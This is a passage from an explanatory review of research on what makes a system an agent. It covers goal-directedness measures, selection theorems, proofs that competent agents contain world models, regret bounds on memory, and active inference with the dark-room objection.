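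Whether we treat a system as an agent can depend on what we want to predict. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) describes a slime mold that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models each of its tubes as adjusting toward a target density and exchanging material with its neighbors, and so expects no improvement from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist treats regions of the mold as small agents and expects them to adapt to unfamiliar disturbances. A cognitive scientist sees no memory or representation of a goal, and so doesn't consider the mold an agent. Experiments can test these researchers' predictions even though they disagree about the word "agent", and Hallgren reports that different predictions hold in different contexts.

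Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They start with variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese does no better by that standard than one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell from its choices whether it wants to be swallowed.

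In both cases the score is zero, because the mouse can't affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for the goal, which the mouse may still have. An experimenter could put some cheese in the maze and observe the mouse again.

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any protein, or just to stop being hungry. Offering it other foods would rule out some of these, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. In practice, we need to distinguish only goals that predict different behavior in situations we care about.

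They also put two mice in the maze and let them compete for the cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the smell, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on how the other chooses, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' method models one agent in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent. This seriously limits its use for markets and committees, whose members respond to one another.

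Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence that the same goal can take many forms inside a network. But it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera, whose classifier examined a model's activity as it processed text and looked for a kind of training, not a particular goal.

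Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may still be useful if people state their assumptions. They prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, which can reveal persistence or sensitivity to norms without anyone specifying a goal.

The dispute over whether a bacterium has one true set of wants began in the comments on Wentworth's 2019 proposal. The commenter who appealed to the intentional stance added that descriptions in terms of wants often predict very little. For example, knowing what a person wants barely helps predict the exact text they will write.

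Wentworth replied that some levels of description are special no matter who is observing, and not merely convenient. For example, the standard equations for a flowing liquid describe each small region by its average density and momentum, which we can predict from the same averages in neighboring regions. If we add further statistics about the molecules' speeds, we may need still more statistics to predict those, and if we drop some of the averages, we can no longer predict the rest.

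The reader answered that a person together with their phone is also a fairly predictable system, so many descriptions would pass a test based on prediction alone. Wentworth expected that stricter conditions, like the one the liquid meets, would leave a single natural description of humans as agents, and that this description would include wants. The liquid makes this plausible, but its density and momentum are not goals. Settling the question for a bacterium would require finding a description that includes wants and predicts its own future the way the liquid's description does.

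### Committees, gaps and changing goals

MacDermott and colleagues' score can show what each kind of unusual system would look like to an observer who assumes one fixed goal. Applying their definition to the switching mouse and three systems from earlier examples gives these scores, in bits per choice:

| System | Best fixed goal | Goal may also depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse with a switch | 0 | The switch: 0.53 |
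| Alice and Bob's market, offered a pepper for a mushroom, with each of them richer half the time | 0 | Who is richer: 1 |
| Pizza committee that keeps whichever topping it has, starting with each half the time | 0 | The starting pizza: 1 |
| Person who can't compare the egg with the album | 0.17 | The pair on offer: 0.33 |

In the last row, the person faces three pairs equally often. They choose at random between the egg and the album, and between the egg with a dollar and the album, but always choose the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. The best single utility function puts the album halfway between the other two prizes. It predicts that the person will take the higher-utility prize 68% of the time in each of the first two pairs and 82% in the third, so it captures only half of the pattern.

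The higher scores in the last column need careful interpretation, because adding a target variable can never lower the score. If the target variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum. An observer can check the market's records and the starting pizza in advance, but a utility function that depends on the pair on offer could fit any choices.

If the mouse's switch is invisible and changes at random before every trial, no measure of behavior can distinguish the mouse from one that tosses a coin. If the switch stays in one position for long stretches, Orseau and colleagues' method could detect the changes from the record of the mouse's behavior. Otherwise the observer has to look inside the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues plan to apply their measure to utility functions that depend on a neural network's hidden states, which would take some of the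 network's internal state into account.

A high score doesn't show whether a system is a committee. The market reaches 1 bit with a single utility function that depends on who is richer, and the vetoes become visible only when someone offers to move wealth from one trader to the other. McGregor and colleagues' framework helps even less because it gives every committee a single goal of some kind, though they list multiple goals and interacting systems among the possible extensions.

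Kenton and colleagues' method can find several agents in one system. In a common machine-learning design, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic responds to changes in how actions lead to rewards, but the actor responds only to the critic. The method therefore identifies two agents, one whose goal is to predict accurately and another whose goal is to choose the actions the critic rates highest. If the observer leaves out the variables that connect them, the method finds a single agent whose goal is reward.

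The proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that each one maximizes expected utility and always breaks ties the same way. That fits the members of Wentworth's committee, but not the committee itself. The informal definition is broader and includes the committee, because the committee adapts to what its actions do. If asking for both toppings started to bring a plain pizza, it would stop asking. But a committee with a preferential gap may not react to a small improvement, so an observer needs to try large changes before concluding that a system isn't an agent. The method also relies on long series of trials, so a system whose goals changed partway through could seem to be responding to the experiment.

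Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices would be the easiest to widen. An observer could add a family of committees and see which family makes the recorded behavior most probable. Each extra committee member would need a penalty large enough to affect the result, as each change of goal already has, because a committee with enough members can fit any transitive preferences.

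## Can competence or prediction replace utility as the mark of an agent?

With committees added, Orseau and colleagues' comparison would still describe systems by what they or their members prefer. Two other lines of research start from competence and prediction instead. In the first, researchers work out what a system must contain if it succeeds at many tasks. In the second, they treat a goal as a kind of prediction that the system acts to make true.

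### What selection favors

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed looking for results about which kinds of agent a selection process will produce, whether the process is evolution, the training of an AI system or competition for profit. The results would describe an agent's "type signature": what parts it has, what mathematical form they take, how they connect, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. For example, organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and Wentworth suggested turning this observation into a general theorem about agents.

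A selection theorem may prove only that any strategy lacking a certain structure does worse than some other strategy, with no mention of selection. We can then expect the structure to appear if the selection process can find the better strategies. *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth's follow-up post, includes both the coherence theorems and the committee account as examples.

The post also discusses Kelly betting. Suppose people can repeatedly bet any share of their money, at even odds, on a coin that lands their way 60% of the time. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but leaves less than a 1% chance of having any money after ten bets. Betting a fifth each time maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and the money grows by about 2% per bet in the long run, which no other rule beats. This result predicts which bettors will still be rich much later,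 but it doesn't give anyone a reason to care about the logarithm of their wealth.

In an older theorem of this kind, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But their proof shows less than that, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. It shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed response a model even if it is the same in every state, so a rock would count as a model of its environment.

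Wentworth's repaired version adds a memory of limited size. The system must store its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks vary enough, the best small memory holds exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to each state of the environment.

A commenter called DragonGod liked the program but doubted that selection always produces agents. Language models trained only to predict text, for example, are powerful but don't fit the usual picture of an agent. DragonGod would prefer theorems about anything an optimization process can produce. A couple of years after the post, another reader remarked that little research of this kind had followed, but several such papers have appeared since.

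### Recovering a world model from success

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of steps, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This definition doesn't require the agent's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

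The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. An observer asks the robot to step left or right, then push the shut door 100 times. The robot succeeds if it steps left and the door opens at most k times, or if it steps right and the door opens more than k times. A perfect robot steps right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onward, so the observer can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time.

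By repeating this for every action in every state, the observer can reconstruct how the whole environment works. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves goals of depth 1,001 with only a tenth of the best possible probability gives the same bound as a perfect agent on goals of depth 101. For the door, that bound is about 0.065. But an agent that only pursues goals about the next state needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this type reveals nothing useful about the size of any single probability.

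They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The models recovered from the agents were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is less than ½. A limit is needed because, with δ = ½, the robot could pass every test of this kind without any information about the door. It could toss a coin to decide whether to step left or right and succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance.

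Levine describes a related theorem about agents that keep performing well when someone changes how the environment works. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one cures the patient. If an experimenter gradually makes the factor more common, the point at which the agent switches treatments shows how effective the agent believes each treatment is. The rewired thermostat fails this kind of test.

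The theorems establish that the agent's behavior contains the information in a world model. They don't show that the agent has a separate component it consults when planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that people can regard even a plain policy as implicitly containing one.

### Bets, regret and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance and allows some of the environment to be hidden. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a certain observation. Let the better bet win with probability ½ + m, where m is the margin, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its chance of winning is then ½ + m − 2mw. Its regret δ is the fraction of the best possible chance that it loses:

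δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

A wrong bet costs more when the margin is larger. So if the margin is at least γ,

w ≤ δ / c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

At a margin of 0.25, the better bet wins 75% of the time and c(γ) is 2/3. An agent with a regret of 0.05 therefore makes the wrong bet with a probability of at most 0.075. At a margin of 0.05, that limit rises to 0.275, because the two bets are almost equally likely to win. The bound also weakens if 0.05 is an average over many bets and only some have large margins. If half have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent can get up to 15% of those wrong.

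An agent needs memory to act well when the best choice depends on something it can no longer observe. Suppose a mouse sees a green or a red light, equally often, and then reaches a junction that always looks the same. The food is on the left 75% of the time after a green light and on the right 75% of the time after a red one. A mouse that has forgotten the light must go left with the same probability, q, in both cases. It therefore picks the less likely side with probability 1 − q after green and q after red, which averages ½. It finds the food half the time instead of three quarters of the time, so its regret is 1/3.

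A mouse with low enough average regret must still have some memory of the light when it reaches the junction. Even if only one test in ten depends on the light, a mouse that forgets it has an average regret of at least 0.033.

The standard coherence theorems assume that agents have no internal state, but Nayebi's result shows that agents need one to do well under hidden conditions. This kind of memory is still compatible with a utility function. The mouse wants food after either light, and its memory changes only its beliefs, which expected utility theory has always allowed. In Alice and Bob's market, by contrast, the internal state determines which goods the market will trade for which others. Nayebi's theorem is therefore not evidence that competent systems must be committees.

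Nayebi proves that if a hidden condition reverses which bet is better, and the tests cover this often enough, a competent agent must keep track of the condition in memory. Nayebi compares the variables that track it to emotions, because they can affect behavior across many tasks. An observer who didn't know about the condition could easily conclude that the agent's goals had changed.

A perfect agent bets the same way whether an observation has a 60% or a 90% chance, so we can't tell which from its bets. Nayebi solves this by offering the agent a lottery with a known chance as an alternative to betting on the observation. If the agent prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, the observation's probability is probably between the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same method to measure utilities. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared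 error in the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01 give a typical error of no more than 0.15.

### Goals supplied from outside

In all these tests, someone other than the agent chooses the goals. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives behavior from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behavior and a world model. Their own method infers the world model from behavior and a goal. Levine notes that we can't recover both the goal and the model from behavior alone without further assumptions, because many pairs fit equally well. For example, we can infer that a taxi driver who quickly reaches any address knows the streets, but not where the driver chooses to go after work.

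The tests also measure performance with a utility function, though the theorems don't assume that the agent has one of its own. Each goal is either achieved or not, so an agent that maximizes its chance of success also maximizes the expected value of a utility function that is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

They also leave out specialists. *E. coli* is good at finding sugar but would fail at almost any other goal, so Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

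### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, tries to describe an agent's own goals. Levine compares it with the utility view, and in both the agent has a world model and updates its beliefs about what it can't see. But instead of a utility function, an "active predictor" has a goal distribution g, which gives high probabilities to the observations the agent wants. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so unwanted observations are the surprising ones. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution gives nearly all the probability to being at 37°C. Getting cold would surprise it, so it wears a coat to stay warm.

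The agent looks for a policy π with a low expected free energy:

F(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ), summed over time steps t.

Here xₜ is the agent's observation at step t, and zₜ is the hidden state of the world. The first term measures how surprising the agent expects its observations to be, given its goal. The second is mutual information, or how much the agent expects each observation to reveal about the hidden state.

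The first term is expected utility in a different notation. If we set u(x) = log g(x), minimizing expected surprise means maximizing expected utility. We can also turn any bounded utility function over observations into a goal distribution. With natural logarithms, three observations with utilities 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Without the information term, active inference is therefore ordinary utility maximization, with a utility that depends only on observations and adds up over time.

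The utility view has no equivalent of the information term. A utility maximizer values information only if it might lead to better decisions, and calculating that value can require planning far ahead. An active predictor values information directly, which Levine describes as a substitute for such planning that requires less computation.

The information term also affects choices between ordinary prizes. Suppose an agent's goal distribution gives tea 70% and coffee 30%, and it can always tell which one it is drinking. It can take tea, take coffee, or use a machine that dispenses tea 70% of the time and coffee otherwise. In bits, the formula gives:

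| Option | Expected surprise | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Coffee | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Machine | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

The agent prefers the machine to either drink, much as Machina's mother prefers a coin toss to giving either child the treat. No utility function over drinks can represent this preference, because a lottery can't have a higher expected utility than its best prize. The information term therefore violates independence. It also gives the scale of utility a meaning it doesn't have in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Multiplying all the utilities by ten would make an active predictor care much less about information, though it wouldn't change a utility maximizer's choices.

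Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, split expected free energy differently, into risk and ambiguity. Risk is how far the predicted course of events departs from the preferred one. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew that course. People who lose their keys at night reduce ambiguity by looking first under a streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) notes that without ambiguity, an agent simply brings its predictions into line with its preferences. That agent isn't a utility maximizer either, because it would still choose the drinks machine, which matches its preferred proportions exactly.

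### The dark room

Critics ask why organisms don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there if they try to avoid surprise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes this objection in a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, and concludes, "There's more to life than that." *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

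The standard answer is that surprise depends on what a creature's model leads it to expect. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of a creature's states, H[S], from their entropy given its model m, H[S|m], and holds that creatures minimize the second. Animals have evolved models in which they are fed and hydrated, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising even if the room is predictable. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a dark room might suit a bat. The information term gives a creature another reason to leave, since there is little to learn in a dark room.

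A weaker reply is that the agent leaves the dark room because it is optimistic about what it will find outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that seeks out dark rooms could be "optimistic" in the same sense, because it expects to find its usual conditions there.

The standard answer works, but it no longer derives goals from prediction alone. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that an agent without preferences minimizes free energy just by making its beliefs fit the world. To make it leave the dark room, we have to add a distribution that makes dark rooms unlikely, and this distribution plays the same role as a utility function. If the agent stayed, we could explain that with a distribution that favored darkness, so, as with the rat in the maze, we have to choose the distribution before seeing the behavior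 we want to predict.

### Which systems the two accounts cover

Wentworth's tests require a wider account to cover every effective goal-seeker and to agree with expected utility where that theory works. The competence theorems and active inference compare as follows:

| | Competence theorems | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Apply only if someone gives the market goals to achieve | One goal distribution over total holdings fails, as one utility function does |
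| Preferential gaps | Not represented, because each goal is simply achieved or missed | Not represented, because expected free energy is a single number |
| Changing goals | Covered if each change comes as a new instruction | Covered if the goal distribution can depend on the past |
| Rocks | Excluded if the tests require varied responses | Not clearly excluded |
| Expected utility | Built into the scoring | Recovered by dropping the information term |

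Wentworth's committee result is the only selection theorem that covers markets and preference gaps directly, and it starts from preferences. Active inference could cover the gaps by using a set of goal distributions instead of one. The person with the egg and the album would then exchange one for the other only if the exchange lowered expected free energy under every distribution in the set. But such a set is a committee in different notation, and the members of Lee and colleagues' composite agents already have utilities that are logarithms of probabilities.

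Da Costa and colleagues let an agent's preferences depend on everything that has happened to it. This accommodates the traveler who prefers New York after Washington and Boston after Philadelphia. But it shares a weakness with utility functions over complete histories, because some set of preferences will fit almost any behavior. They call their framework universal because any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences.

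Competence is a better criterion for excluding rocks. Nayebi requires that each of the two possible bets be clearly right in a reasonable share of tests, so a system can't score well by always making the same bet. A rock fails because it can't vary its response.

Da Costa and colleagues start with a system and its surroundings changing together at random, which they accept describes particles in a heat bath as well as it describes people. To separate the two, they require an agent to respond deterministically to its surroundings, given a detailed enough description of them. This rules out small particles but not a rock, which is large enough to obey classical mechanics. They also identify an agent's preferences with the probabilities of what will happen given its past, so a rock that always stays put would count as preferring to stay put. Their account separates the states an agent controls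 from those it only observes, so it could exclude the rock for having no actions. But this requires us to know what a system controls before we apply the account, and that is much of what we wanted a definition of agency to tell us.
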